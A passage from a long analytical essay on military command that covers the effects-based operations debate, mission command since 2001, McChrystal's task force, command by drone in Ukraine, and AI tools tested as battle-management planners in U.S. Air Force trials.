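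Mattis similarly inserts "(EBO)" to explain which doctrine the Israeli general Amiram Levin meant when he called it "a completely mistaken concept". But Levin was condemning all of Halutz's doctrine. He also complained that it relied on the commander's genius at the expense of proper staff work, which is almost the reverse of Mattis's charge that staffs, not commanders, lead EBO.

Matthews himself was more cautious. He concluded that the war did "not call for an indictment of EBO per se", but showed that effects-based operations could not succeed without ground manoeuvre. Mattis made the same point about ground manoeuvre in almost the same words, but he also condemned EBO itself.

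Jim Daniel, a retired American artillery officer, reached a similar view after serving on two staffs. In *Live on, EBO* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), he recalls that EBO helped Pacific Command's staff rewrite its war plans and assess its relief work after the Asian tsunami of late 2004. A regional command had the time and people for long analysis. He found EBO less useful at the operational level, where events moved faster than the assessments, and thought it did not belong in brigades or smaller units. When he joined the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2005, its planners resisted his effects team as a parallel staff until the team began working within the ordinary planning cycle, on questions such as how to spend money and train police. Tira likewise thought the new Israeli language should have stayed at the higher levels of command, and blamed much of the confusion on its spread to lower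 ones.

### "Shock and awe"

Mattis also argued that precision attacks alone had been ineffective in the Gulf War, in Kosovo, and in the U.S. "shock and awe" air strikes that opened the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, asked what standard he could be using, since they regarded the Gulf War and Kosovo as proof that effects-based operations worked in combat.

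Ken White, a critic of EBO, answered them in a comment on Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008). He wrote that troops entering Kuwait in 1991 found most of Saddam's men and equipment largely intact, though the men were demoralized, and that NATO had bombed many decoys in Kosovo. He thought the 2003 attacks combined the flaws of both campaigns and also had an embarrassing name.

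The dispute over 2003 is particularly hard to settle because American ground forces invaded Iraq at nearly the same time as the air attacks began. Tira, who blamed Israel's zeal for EBO for much of what went wrong in Lebanon, thought the Americans had used it sensibly in 2003, to prepare the way for their ground forces rather than to replace them. The campaign was therefore not a test of whether precision attacks can succeed without an army.

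Some of EBO's defenders did not claim 2003 as a success either. *Improvisation Won't Do It*, a 2008 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites the Gulf War, Kosovo and the first months in Afghanistan as successes. It reports that airmen believed an effects-based approach might have prevented the disaster that followed the invasion of Iraq, by making commanders decide what outcome they wanted and what it would take. Mattis counted the invasion's opening attacks as a failure of EBO, while these airmen blamed the failed occupation on not using it. Both could be right, since they were talking about different stages of the war.

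This flexibility was one of the critics' main complaints. White quoted another commentator, Wilf Owen, who called EBO a "shape shifter". Its supporters credited it with successes in hindsight and described failures as EBO done badly. Boyd's admirers have defended the OODA loop in a similar way.

### The replies

The defenders' best argument was that Mattis had blamed EBO for faults that Joint Forces Command had added to it. Carpenter and Andrews wrote that the command had made a valuable idea unusable by "promising unattainable predictability" and tying it to the deterministic computer models of ONA and SoSA. They argued that it should have separated the sound parts of EBO from these additions. Deptula agreed that the command's version had become "too prescriptive and over-engineered", nearly the same words as one of the nine criticisms. He later said that he and Mattis both thought some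 of what the command had done in the early 2000s was not what EBO was about.

Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer who had taught doctrine, supports this history in *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009). He writes that the Air Force objected strenuously to including ONA and parts of SoSA, but mostly in doctrine offices and academic settings where few others noticed. He quotes Air Force doctrine that foreseeing effects "can never be a perfect science", and a warning in a joint manual that causes may be difficult to predict. The Air Force doctrine also assigns tasks through mission-type orders and leaves the choice of weapons to the lowest appropriate level. According to the Army's 2008 manual, which he cites in support, stating effects in joint orders would reinforce mission command.

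Even Van Riper partly agreed. He thought Deptula and Warden had been right to make targeting officers consider systems instead of separate targets, and that Joint Forces Command's variant had done the most damage. He still welcomed the order, in a piece titled "There Was No Baby in the Bathwater". General Kernan's wish in 2002 to "predict with certainty" also suggests that the strongest promises came from Joint Forces Command.

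Hukill's quotations are weaker evidence of what EBO originally meant than he hopes. By his own account, the Air Force did not explain EBO well in doctrine until 2004, and joint doctrine did not until 2006, when critics had already been attacking its claims to prediction for years. The command's 2004 pamphlet contained similar warnings, but the command still built the database. Lebanon is a harder problem for EBO's defenders, because Israel's campaign went wrong without ONA. Halutz's mistake was an airman's overconfidence in air attack. Deptula could fairly reply that he had never proposed doing without ground forces when a campaign needed them.

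Tomislav Ruby, in an article published alongside Mattis's, argued that no individual could kill a concept and that the memorandum had revived the debate. Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force general, urged the heads of other commands to "ignore" the memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal's *More on EBO (Updated)* (2008).

Correll saw the dispute largely as a fight between services. If air power could win wars by paralysing an enemy, the ground forces stood to lose money and influence, and Correll thought their advocates had been trying to get rid of EBO for years. He quoted Gary Cheek, an Army colonel, who said many senior Army leaders saw EBO as an attempt by bombing enthusiasts "to line Air Force coffers". Correll also pointed out that Mattis had endorsed Van Riper's attack on EBO in 2005, before coming to Joint Forces Command, so the result of the thorough evaluation Mattis claimed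 to have made there was probably predictable.

The rivalry between the services, though real, does not show who was right. The Air Force had as much to gain from EBO as the Army had to lose, and Correll had spent 18 years editing the magazine of an association that supports the Air Force. Daniel, an Army man who liked EBO, and Tira, an Israeli air force planner who criticized his own side's use of it, had less obvious reasons for their positions.

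### What the Air Force kept

The Air Force made no public response to the order in 2008. The defense secretary, Robert Gates, had just dismissed its civilian head and its chief of staff. EBO nevertheless stayed in Air Force doctrine, while Joint Forces Command closed in 2011. By January 2013 the Air Force was preparing a new manual on operations and planning that gathered its scattered material on EBO. The manual used the milder name "effects-based approach to operations" and left out Joint Forces Command's software.

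According to Correll, the new manual describes the approach above all as "a way of thinking" that does not require any particular strategy. The commander may annihilate the enemy's army or wear it down, as long as he remembers that the purpose is to make the enemy do his will. Major General Thomas Andersen, who ran the Air Force's doctrine centre, put the principle as "operations are driven by desired ends".

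In this form EBO avoids nearly everything on Mattis's list, including the promise of prediction. It also differs little from what Mattis wanted instead, since he too asked commanders to start from the ends and choose their means accordingly, and Moltke could have accepted it. But because it is compatible with every strategy, it is no help in choosing between them, and no campaign could show that it was wrong.

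## Mission command in practice since 2001

When General Mattis told his staff in 2008 to return to mission-type orders, American forces had been fighting in Afghanistan for nearly seven years and in Iraq for five. Drones sent live video to their headquarters, and computer networks could show a captain and a general the same map. In 2012 the Army made mission command its official term for all aspects of command, but its generals soon complained that officers did not practise it.

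### The manuals of 2012 and 2019

The U.S. Army's May 2012 manual set out six principles of mission command. Commanders were to build trust within their teams, create a shared understanding of the situation, state a clear intent, write mission orders, accept prudent risks, and expect "disciplined initiative", which means acting without orders but within the commander's intent. The 2019 edition kept all six in shorter wording and added competence as a seventh, as an article in Small Wars Journal points out.

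Doubts about subordinates' competence give a commander a respectable reason to hold on to decisions. The U.S. Army now tells commanders to decide how much to delegate by considering, among other things, their unit's training, cohesion and trust, how closely its parts must work together, and the risk and legal ambiguity of the task. Major General Douglas Crissman, who wrote with General Stephen Townsend in 2019 about reviving mission command, said in C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more — or less — micromanagement?* that mission command "is not the opposite of micromanagement". He meant that a leader should apply as much control as the situation needs. This advice is sensible, but it makes the doctrine hard to break, because an officer who controls everything can nearly always cite one of the Army's factors as a reason.

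The Army's recent model of good practice is the "thunder runs" of April 2003, in which armoured columns of the 3rd Infantry Division drove into Baghdad. David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, credits his superiors with stating a clear intent, trusting their subordinates, and "underwriting the risks that they took", which means accepting the blame if things went wrong. Perkins played a large part in the operation he was praising, and the Iraqi army was already collapsing. His point about blame still matters, because subordinates who expect to be blamed alone have good reason to ask permission before acting.

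Townsend, then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, admitted in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training, which had left junior officers few chances to lead. A 2026 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reviewed 52 student projects on mission command and found that students complained of bureaucratic procedures in garrison (on base). None of these complaints involves drones or video. Officers who learn in garrison to seek approval for everything may well carry the habit to war.

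According to Task & Purpose, Army leaders claim to practise mission command, but in private even the most senior complain about rampant micromanagement. Most of the evidence on American practice consists of such complaints. They are too common to dismiss, but they cannot establish how often superiors interfere or whether the interference does harm.

### The view from headquarters

General Mark Milley, the Army's chief of staff, criticized officers who used information technology to micromanage their troops. Nextgov's *Army Wants to Let Troops off the 'Digital Leash'* (2017) connects his criticism to the jammers, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons that he expected future enemies to use. He also expected more fighting in cities, where, according to Breaking Defense (2017), concrete blocks radio signals and buildings separate small units from one another. Milley's case for delegation therefore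 relied heavily on his expectation that communications would fail.

The American field regulations of 1905, which the Army quotes in its 2019 manual, tell officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order will take a considerable time to arrive, because the situation may change on the way. Live video and a good radio seem to remove that objection, because a colonel can watch a platoon, speak to its lieutenant and see the result within seconds.

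Commanders watching live video are strongly tempted to intervene, partly because of a rule that the Army has never relaxed. They may delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what their subordinates do. Suppose a colonel sees a lieutenant choose a route that looks dangerous. If he says nothing and soldiers die, he is responsible, and a recording will prove that he was watching. If he intervenes and his own route turns out worse, he at least tried to help. The lieutenant will later wait for instructions, but nobody will trace that back to the colonel. Before live video, the colonel could not have known about the route and so did not face this choice, unless he was watching from a helicopter, as some commanders did in Vietnam.

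Suthoff (2019), in *What's Really Wrong with Mission Command*, blames e-mail, full-motion video and the Army's command software for eroding trust at every level from battalion to corps. But he regards junior officers' loss of confidence as a symptom, and thinks the underlying problem is that the Army does not underwrite acceptable risks.

Recent student work at Air University, the U.S. Air Force's centre for officer education, describes the same pattern. Major Salvatore Corrado argued in a 2025 thesis that senior leaders watching data feeds feel compelled to step in when a tactical commander departs even slightly from what they expected, and that subordinates then lose the habit of deciding. Captain Esther Yoon wrote in 2021 that connecting every aircraft and vehicle to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff, which makes each member more averse to risk. But Captain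 Stephanie Albanese argued in 2025 that much of the need for mission-type leadership may disappear if a senior commander has exactly the same information as the subordinate at the front.

In the same year, Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald thought a common picture could help subordinates act independently, because each would know what the others were doing. All of these officers were writing while on courses, and none measured how commanders behave. McDonald and Albanese could both be right, because a general can use the same screen to move a captain's platoons that the captain uses to coordinate with his neighbours.

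Roger McDermott, a specialist on the Russian armed forces, disputes Albanese's premise. In Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, he points out that a blue icon on a map shows a company's position but may not show whether its leader has slept in the past two days, whether two platoons have lost their best sergeants, or whether the men trust their replacements. Some of this could be sent as data, such as the loss of two sergeants. Trust is harder to report, and a captain who doubts his own men may keep that to himself.

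McDermott takes his main example from Aleksandr Svechin, who left Russian general headquarters in 1915 to command a regiment and found that the troops looked nothing like the army he had imagined. In August 1915 his division ordered him to stay forward and guard the flank of another corps, but he had already been withdrawing for hours when the order arrived. The division then sent him something close to a reprimand, although its commander told him in person that he approved of the withdrawal. The staff had written the rebuke to protect itself in its dealings with the other corps. Live video would probably have prevented the late order, but it would not have stopped a staff from writing such letters and might have given it more material for them.

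A brigade headquarters also has far more capacity than a company commander to use the information they share. In Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat*, Wayne Culbreth, a major who develops decision software for tactical commanders, describes a brigade headquarters where about 150 people interpret the feeds on large displays. The company commander has much the same map and video on one tablet in a basement under shellfire, while his second-in-command is probably running supplies and his first sergeant is moving the wounded. Culbreth fears that brigade staffs who can type straight to a platoon leader's device will recreate France's methodical battle of 1940 in software. He describes this as something the Army's new network makes possible, and gives no cases of a staff doing it. The comparison with 1940 is also imperfect, because an American brigade would have live pictures where the French had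 stale reports. The danger he identifies is that junior commanders will be overloaded with information, a problem the French did not have.

### McChrystal's task force

The special operations force that fought al-Qaeda in Iraq combined heavy surveillance with extensive delegation. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, calls it Task Force 714. General Stanley McChrystal took command in 2003. Its units had trained for rare missions such as hostage rescue and were used to secrecy, even towards other American agencies. They carried out 18 raids across Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, and kept up that monthly rate into 2009.

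McChrystal brought people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies into a joint organization with the raiding units. They worked in a cycle: find a suspect, fix his location, "finish" him by capture or killing, exploit the phones, papers and prisoners from the raid, analyse what they revealed, and pass the results to everyone who could use them. According to the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, the main effort shifted from the raids to exploiting and analysing what they produced, so that each raid supplied leads for others.

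Subordinates at every level were to know the wider situation and act without asking for guidance. McChrystal's staff had been bringing him intelligence about targets after he had gone to bed and discussing the options with him. According to County News, he told them to use their own judgment in authorizing airstrikes so that they would not miss opportunities. The task force was carrying out 300 raids a month, or about ten a night. If each had needed half an hour of his attention, he would have spent five hours a night approving them.

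In van Creveld's terms, McChrystal chose to process more information. Collins's *Dismantling al-Qaida in Iraq* lists more liaison officers, better interrogation, more surveillance, and more work on captured documents and media. But McChrystal did not have to make the decisions himself, because the people making them had the information too. Fighter Command had divided the work similarly in 1940.

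McChrystal also gave up on the kind of precision that Joint Forces Command had hoped to get from its system-of-systems analysis. He told Shultz that trying to find the one key person or node in a network was "a fool's mission" and "beyond what we could know". He chose instead to remove middle-ranking commanders and managers faster than al-Qaeda could replace them, so that the replacements would be younger and less experienced. This was attrition, which Westmoreland had also attempted, but the task force had a better measure than a body count. Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy, says the task force tracked how far a bomb-making cell's output fell after raids and how long the cell took to recover, then hit it again.

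The raids' effect on the war is much harder to judge. Weekly acts of violence in Iraq passed 1,400 in September 2006 and reached nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007, a year after the task force had reached 300 raids a month. By the end of 2009, weekly violence had dropped below 200 acts. In that time the United States had also adopted a new counterinsurgency strategy and sent 30,000 more troops, and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in the Awakening. In Anbar province, weekly attacks fell from 450 at the start of January 2007 to about 150 four months later, which Shultz credits largely to the Marines' work with the tribes and local police. According to a study he quotes, without the Awakening, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the reinforcements left.

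Shultz nevertheless thinks the raids were essential, because ordinary troops could not reach al-Qaeda's hidden organization. McChrystal's raiding teams told him at the end of 2006 that the enemy was cracking, although violence was still rising, and prisoners and intercepted messages later supported their assessment. But nearly everyone Shultz quotes on this question helped to run the raids. LobeLog's *Management by McChrystal* accepts the figures and calls the method effective at killing and capturing people but counterproductive. McChrystal himself warned that al-Qaeda in Iraq could return while the political causes of the war remained, and its successor, the Islamic State, captured Mosul in 2014.

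The rise in raids is good evidence that delegation can greatly increase how much an organization does, at least when its members are as carefully selected as these were. The task force also had advantages that a general holding a river line lacks. Al-Qaeda could not jam its communications or bomb its headquarters, the raids were similar enough for teams to learn from repetition, and one bad raid did not endanger the rest.

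### Hierarchies and self-organizing teams in the laboratory

While McChrystal was reorganizing his force, researchers were trying to test a related idea with controlled experiments. Supporters of network-centric warfare, an American theory of the late 1990s, held that connecting a force's members would give them better shared information, and so better understanding, decisions and actions. David Alberts and Richard Hayes developed this into the "edge" organization, in which the people at the bottom have both the information and the right to decide. Researchers compared it with a hierarchy using a computer game called ELICIT, in which a team has to uncover a fictional terrorist plot.

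Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran the game at an American university with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. Each game has 17 roles and 68 clues. Each player receives two clues at the start, a third after five minutes and a fourth after ten, and no player can solve the plot from their own clues alone. Players may not talk, but they can send clues directly to one another or post them on shared screens. At the end, each player submits one answer on who will attack what, where and when.

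In the hierarchy, a leader supervised four teams, each responsible for one of the four questions. In the edge version, nobody had a rank and players divided up the work as they liked. Four groups played four games each, producing 210 usable answers over 16 sessions. Leweling and Nissen scored speed from 0, for the slowest answer in any session, to 1, for an instant one. Edge players averaged 0.47 and players in hierarchies 0.33, which correspond to answer times of about 34 and 44 minutes. Edge players also scored slightly higher on accuracy, 0.69 against 0.66, but that difference could be due to chance.

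The edge teams' speed advantage seems to depend on whether players exchanged postcards. In half the sessions, the experimenter carried handwritten postcards between players at fixed intervals, each giving the sender's current guess at the answer. Players in a hierarchy could write only to their immediate superior or subordinates. In these sessions, edge players averaged 0.47 for speed and players in hierarchies 0.25, a gap of about 14 minutes. Without postcards, the hierarchies scored 0.47 and the edge teams 0.45. The hierarchies with postcards may have been slow mainly because people waited for guesses to pass up and down the chain, which is how Boyd expected an army with many levels to lose time. However, postcards improved accuracy.

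The comparison without postcards is also flawed, because one group, made up of doctoral students, always played as an edge team, and the other, with backgrounds in special operations or intelligence, always played as a hierarchy. The two groups that switched structures, both with postcards, are better evidence. One got about 15 minutes faster in its first game after switching from a hierarchy to an edge team. The other made the reverse switch and got more than 20 minutes slower in its first game as a hierarchy, then recovered.

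The quoted odds of more than a thousand to one against the speed difference being chance are too high, because players in the same session shared clues and their 210 answers were therefore not independent. The experiment also changed two things at once, since most players in the hierarchy could read only their own team's screen and so had less information as well as less freedom. McChrystal kept ranks and teams but shared information widely, and Leweling and Nissen did not test that kind of hierarchy.

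Stanton, Walker and Sorensen, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, examined who communicated with whom in ELICIT games at seven sites, from Singapore to West Point. Teams of both kinds resembled a star, in which most messages pass through a central hub, although the researchers had expected edge teams to form a loose web. At five of the seven sites, the edge teams were closer to a star than the hierarchies were. The researchers think this happened because the game has one fixed answer that somebody must assemble from scattered pieces, and a hub suits that work. They suspect that a task that kept changing would lead teams to organize differently.

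Manso replaced the human players with software agents and tested several arrangements, from a force whose parts hardly cooperate to a full edge organization. The more networked arrangements produced more shared awareness, as the theory predicts. But an intermediate one, called Coordinated C2, used the least effort relative to its results, which he had not expected.

By then NATO's researchers had also moved away from a single ideal. The alliance's earlier model aimed to bring all its members eventually to edge command, a goal that NATO later described as arguably a "one size fits all" idealization. NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility*, which draws on case studies and simulations, concludes that a force needs to notice when circumstances have changed, know which way of commanding now suits them, and be able to switch to it. Slides from 2017 titled *C2 Agility* likewise state that no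 single approach suits every mission.

That conclusion is hard to dispute, but like the Army's list of considerations, it leaves a commander to work out which situation he is in. The most useful claim is that switching is a separate skill. The student group that went from edge to hierarchy lost more than 20 minutes at first, though the same people were playing the same kind of game. An army that controls its captains closely in garrison and expects them to use their initiative in war is also asking them to switch, under much worse conditions.

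### Ukraine in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 followed a plan that a small circle in Moscow had kept very secret. Russian columns advanced along several widely separated routes, and the planners evidently expected the government in Kyiv to fall within days. Many soldiers learned only hours before crossing the border that they were going to war, so their officers had little time to study their tasks or prepare alternatives.

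On the first morning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian helicopters landed airborne troops at Hostomel, an airfield just outside Kyiv, where transport aircraft were to bring in reinforcements. Nearby Ukrainian units counter-attacked and shelled the runway, and the transports did not come. North of the city, the main Russian column stalled. Local units and volunteers ambushed it, often without much direction from above, and the Russians had withdrawn from the region by early April.

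Local initiative helped Ukraine defend Kyiv, but so did an important central decision to disperse aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack. The defence is therefore not simply a victory of mission command over centralized planning, as people often present it. The Russian plan failed mainly because it assumed a political collapse. Secrecy made the failure worse. Unlike Moltke's generals in 1870, who knew the purpose of their campaign, Russian commanders who knew of no purpose beyond reaching Kyiv had little to guide them when the collapse did not happen.

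### Command by drone

Once the front had hardened, both armies flew large numbers of cheap drones over it, and commanders began to direct fighting from screens. A reporter for UnHerd describes a Ukrainian brigade's command centre in a bunker behind the line. Three monitors showed nine drone views of different parts of 20 kilometres of trenches, or about one view for every two kilometres. Four men watched the monitors while the brigade commander stood in the middle of the room recording voice messages on his phone.

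People who watch a fight on a screen experience it differently from the people in it. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025), reporters in the command post of the 412th Nemesis Regiment watch a Russian tank appear on a night-vision feed, its gun still hot from firing. They write that they would have felt dread in the field, but at the monitor they felt a hunter's excitement. A commander who is not afraid may judge the situation better, but he may also order men across an open field more readily than if he had to cross it with them.

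A shared picture of the battlefield can speed up decisions without moving them to a higher level. A Modern War Institute article compares Ukraine's DELTA system with American practice. DELTA's users at different levels work in the same browser-based environment, where they choose the video streams they need and mark targets on a common map. Software picks out vehicles for a person to confirm. In the usual American process, a report goes up to an intelligence section, then to a headquarters that sets priorities and chooses a weapon, and the order comes back down. Each step takes time, and the target may drive into cover before the process is finished. DELTA lets an observer and a drone crew find each other directly, but a brigade commander can see the same screen and could use it to interfere.

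Russian practice is more centralized. According to Trench Art's *Russian Infantry Are Now Carrying Their Own Drones Into Combat* (2025), battalion or brigade headquarters control most of Russia's small surveillance drones. The crews usually sit in a dugout or basement within about nine miles of the drone and send the imagery to headquarters, which uses it to help guide groups of a few soldiers across no-man's-land.

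By late 2025, small Russian groups were creeping into Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, through a zone about twenty kilometres deep that drones watched constantly. Culbreth reports that the defenders could see the Russians infiltrating block by block but lacked the infantry, and the capacity to command it, to respond in time. He uses this to argue that more data can make command harder, but it supports at least as well the argument that Ukraine needed more infantry, a shortage the defenders themselves complained about.

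### When closer control helped

Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes a meeting in late 2024 with an officer called Pip, whose team coordinated drone pilots with infantry in the trenches. When Russian soldiers approached, the infantry fired machine guns. The Russians lay down and stopped watching the sky, and the drones attacked them. Two units that cannot see each other would struggle to time this on their own. Like Fighter Command's controllers, Pip's team had a better view for timing the attack and left the flying to the pilot.

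Russia's guided assault groups are a harder case for advocates of mission command. Soldiers on the ground can see little beyond the next tree line, while the operator of a drone above them can often see who is waiting behind it. Many Russian assault troops have also had very little training and may be unable to choose a good route for themselves. The U.S. Army's own criteria call for tighter control of troops with low training, cohesion and trust, so an American general could use them to defend the Russian method. But soldiers who follow a drone operator's instructions get little practice at making decisions, so the method helps keep them dependent on tight control.

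Even the Russians have had to give up some control over their squads. By December 2025, according to Trench Art, their infantry were carrying surveillance drones into combat themselves, which helped them infiltrate deeper. Headquarters can direct a squad only as far as the headquarters' drones can fly and transmit, and beyond that the soldiers have to do their own reconnaissance and make more of their own decisions.

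In all these cases, headquarters could see something important that the soldiers could not, had time to tell them, and was dealing with only a few units at once. The colonel who corrects a lieutenant's route from live video often lacks other information, because the lieutenant may be avoiding something the camera does not show. The colonel is also neglecting other work. Moltke warned, in a passage the Army reprints, that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's tasks and adds to his own until he cannot do them all. The brigade commander in the bunker could perhaps run one trench raid very well, but meanwhile nobody would be watching the other 18 kilometres for him.

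### When the screens go black

While the UnHerd reporter was in the bunker, two of the brigade's video streams cut out, and a message said they would return. Such interruptions are normal. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships* describes radio jamming in Ukraine as continuous on both sides, with jammers in every combat brigade and protection against jamming down to the platoon. Forces also jam their own side by accident. Some part of the radio spectrum is always available, though, so links usually work for a while and then fail. Both armies now fly some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect, but the soldiers below still depend on radios that can be jammed.

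An unreliable link can be worse for a headquarters than none. A company commander who knows he will hear nothing for a day has to decide for himself, but one whose picture usually comes back within minutes may wait for it, and the Russians or Ukrainians opposite him may use that time to act. Spohn's advice to write every order as if no correction could arrive suits this situation well, even though most corrections in Ukraine probably do arrive.

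McDermott's account of Svechin includes an example of decentralized command. On the night of 29 August 1915, Svechin's regiment had to withdraw to a new line while communications were broken and higher headquarters was unsure of the situation. His battalion commanders organized the withdrawal so well that he mostly watched, and the regiment arrived in good order with its equipment. McDermott warns that decentralization without competent subordinates would have produced disorder. The U.S. Army made the same point when it added competence to its principles of mission command.

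Culbreth wants the Army to build its doctrine into the software. The system would limit which headquarters can send instructions to a platoon, filter what reaches a captain according to the commander's intent, and measure the captain's mental workload as carefully as network speed. McDermott asks for exercises in which communications collapse and reports from the front contradict the digital picture. Both proposals would be fairly inexpensive to try, but a general who has given up the ability to intervene will still be responsible when a platoon takes the wrong route.

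## AI as planner and staff officer

The brigade commander in the Ukrainian bunker could run one trench raid closely only by neglecting the rest of his front. Software that does part of a staff's analysis might let him attend to both. It might also give a company commander with one tablet some of the help that a brigade headquarters gets from 150 people. Officers who have tried such software disagree about whether brigade or company commanders will gain more from it.

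### Learning to win at StarCraft and Dota

In a 2021 report for the U.S. Air Force, RAND asked whether AI could help with military planning and command. One reason was that AI systems had begun to beat the best human players at increasingly complex games.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map that each can see only where they have units. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained a program called AlphaStar on records of human games and then had many versions of it play one another. In matches made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. By October it was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players. In April 2019 a system built by OpenAI beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. The match used a reduced list of heroes. The system had learned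 by playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself over ten months.

The games made central direction easy because they removed nearly all of what Clausewitz called friction, though they kept much of the fog. Orders took effect almost at once, and no unit misunderstood them, got tired or refused. The program knew immediately and accurately whatever a unit saw. The rules stayed the same, so the program could prepare for the real contest by playing against itself, whereas no army can fight its next war thousands of times beforehand.

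The results still count against the common argument that hidden information and a thinking opponent are enough by themselves to defeat central direction. The human players hid their forces and adapted as they played, and they lost anyway. These two conditions may be enough when reports are slow, subordinates are unreliable and nobody can rehearse.

OpenAI's system was also less centralized than it looked. Each of the five heroes had its own copy of one network, and the copies could not send each other messages. They co-operated because the game shows team-mates nearly the same information and because all five had learned the same habits. Boyd hoped that officers with common training would work together in this way, though no two officers are as alike as these copies. The drawback is that identical copies share any weakness an opponent finds. In a later exhibition game, one of the professionals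 beat a newer version of AlphaStar partly by raiding its base repeatedly, because it kept bringing its whole army back in response.

### Language models as staff officers

Most of the recent military tools rely on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text. A staff officer can give one a situation report, the commander's intent and tables of weapons data, and ask it for courses of action.

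*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists the main American contracts. In November 2024 Scale AI offered Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model adapted to draft courses of action and analyse adversaries. Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded to Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril in March 2025, is meant to read large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action in automated war games. The American commands for the Pacific and Europe were to get it first. Drinkall distinguishes such tools from software that only gathers and displays information, because a tool that proposes plans also affects which choices a commander considers.

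Automated war games would remove one obstacle that Joint Forces Command faced, because a program can quickly check how hundreds of actions would affect one another. It can also replay the same battle many times, as General Kernan wanted. But each replay would start from the same assumptions about the enemy. The controllers in Millennium Challenge assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had bombed its communications, and replaying the battle would not have tested that assumption. A good model might well have suggested couriers, but only if someone had asked it to play Red and not just to score Blue's attacks.

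### The Air Force's trials

The fullest public comparison of machines with human planners comes from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, software teams, mostly from private companies, build tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Officers and enlisted personnel then try the tools on simulated problems. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined three such tools. The main results below come from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, DVIDS's official account, *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

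| Trial | Task | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, with 48 per cent valid | Under a minute, with 97 per cent valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match forces to them, draft courses of action | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account |

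Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the first sprint had cut the average decision time sevenfold.

In DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force found that some of the machines' options would not have worked, such as a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a target under cloud. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the software was about as accurate as the human teams, and changing one algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly twenty problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. No commander can read 300 plans for hitting one target, so something has to rank them, and whoever writes the ranking rule makes part of the commander's decision.

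The task in DASH 3 was harder. The tools and the human teams had to plan air strikes, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electronic signal, and protect a Navy vessel drifting without power. John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel who ran the trial, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use.

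People and machines received the same briefing of about twenty pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The people forgot or misremembered parts of it under stress. The best software retained all of it, but its developers had first tidied every spreadsheet and rewritten the text into a form it could use. The headline figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and neither account gives a score for the other tools. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Some of the gap between 48 and 97 per cent would probably remain, because it is so large.

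The trial could not show whether the tools had overcome the problem with cloud. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organizers added its effects by hand, as closed airfields or delays. The 97 per cent figure is therefore little guide to whether a machine would now choose the right weapon in bad weather.

Drafting courses of action is only one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If each step were 97 per cent reliable and errors were independent and went uncorrected, about two plans in three would contain no mistakes. This is one reason to chain the tools together and test the result, as in MASH. The first tool sorted incoming information and identified objects, the second matched available forces to them, and the third wrote several courses of action. Ohlund said in the summer that the Air Force was still analysing the data, but that early trends resembled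 the earlier results.

All these scores rate proposals without measuring how an enemy would have responded. The briefing in DASH 3 included the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target, and problems of range, fuel and timing have answers that a staff can check. Mattis opposed effects-based operations but accepted that planners could work in this way on closed systems. The trials are good evidence that software can now do such work faster than officers and, at least sometimes, better, but they don't show whether it can predict what a government will do.

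### Tools already in use

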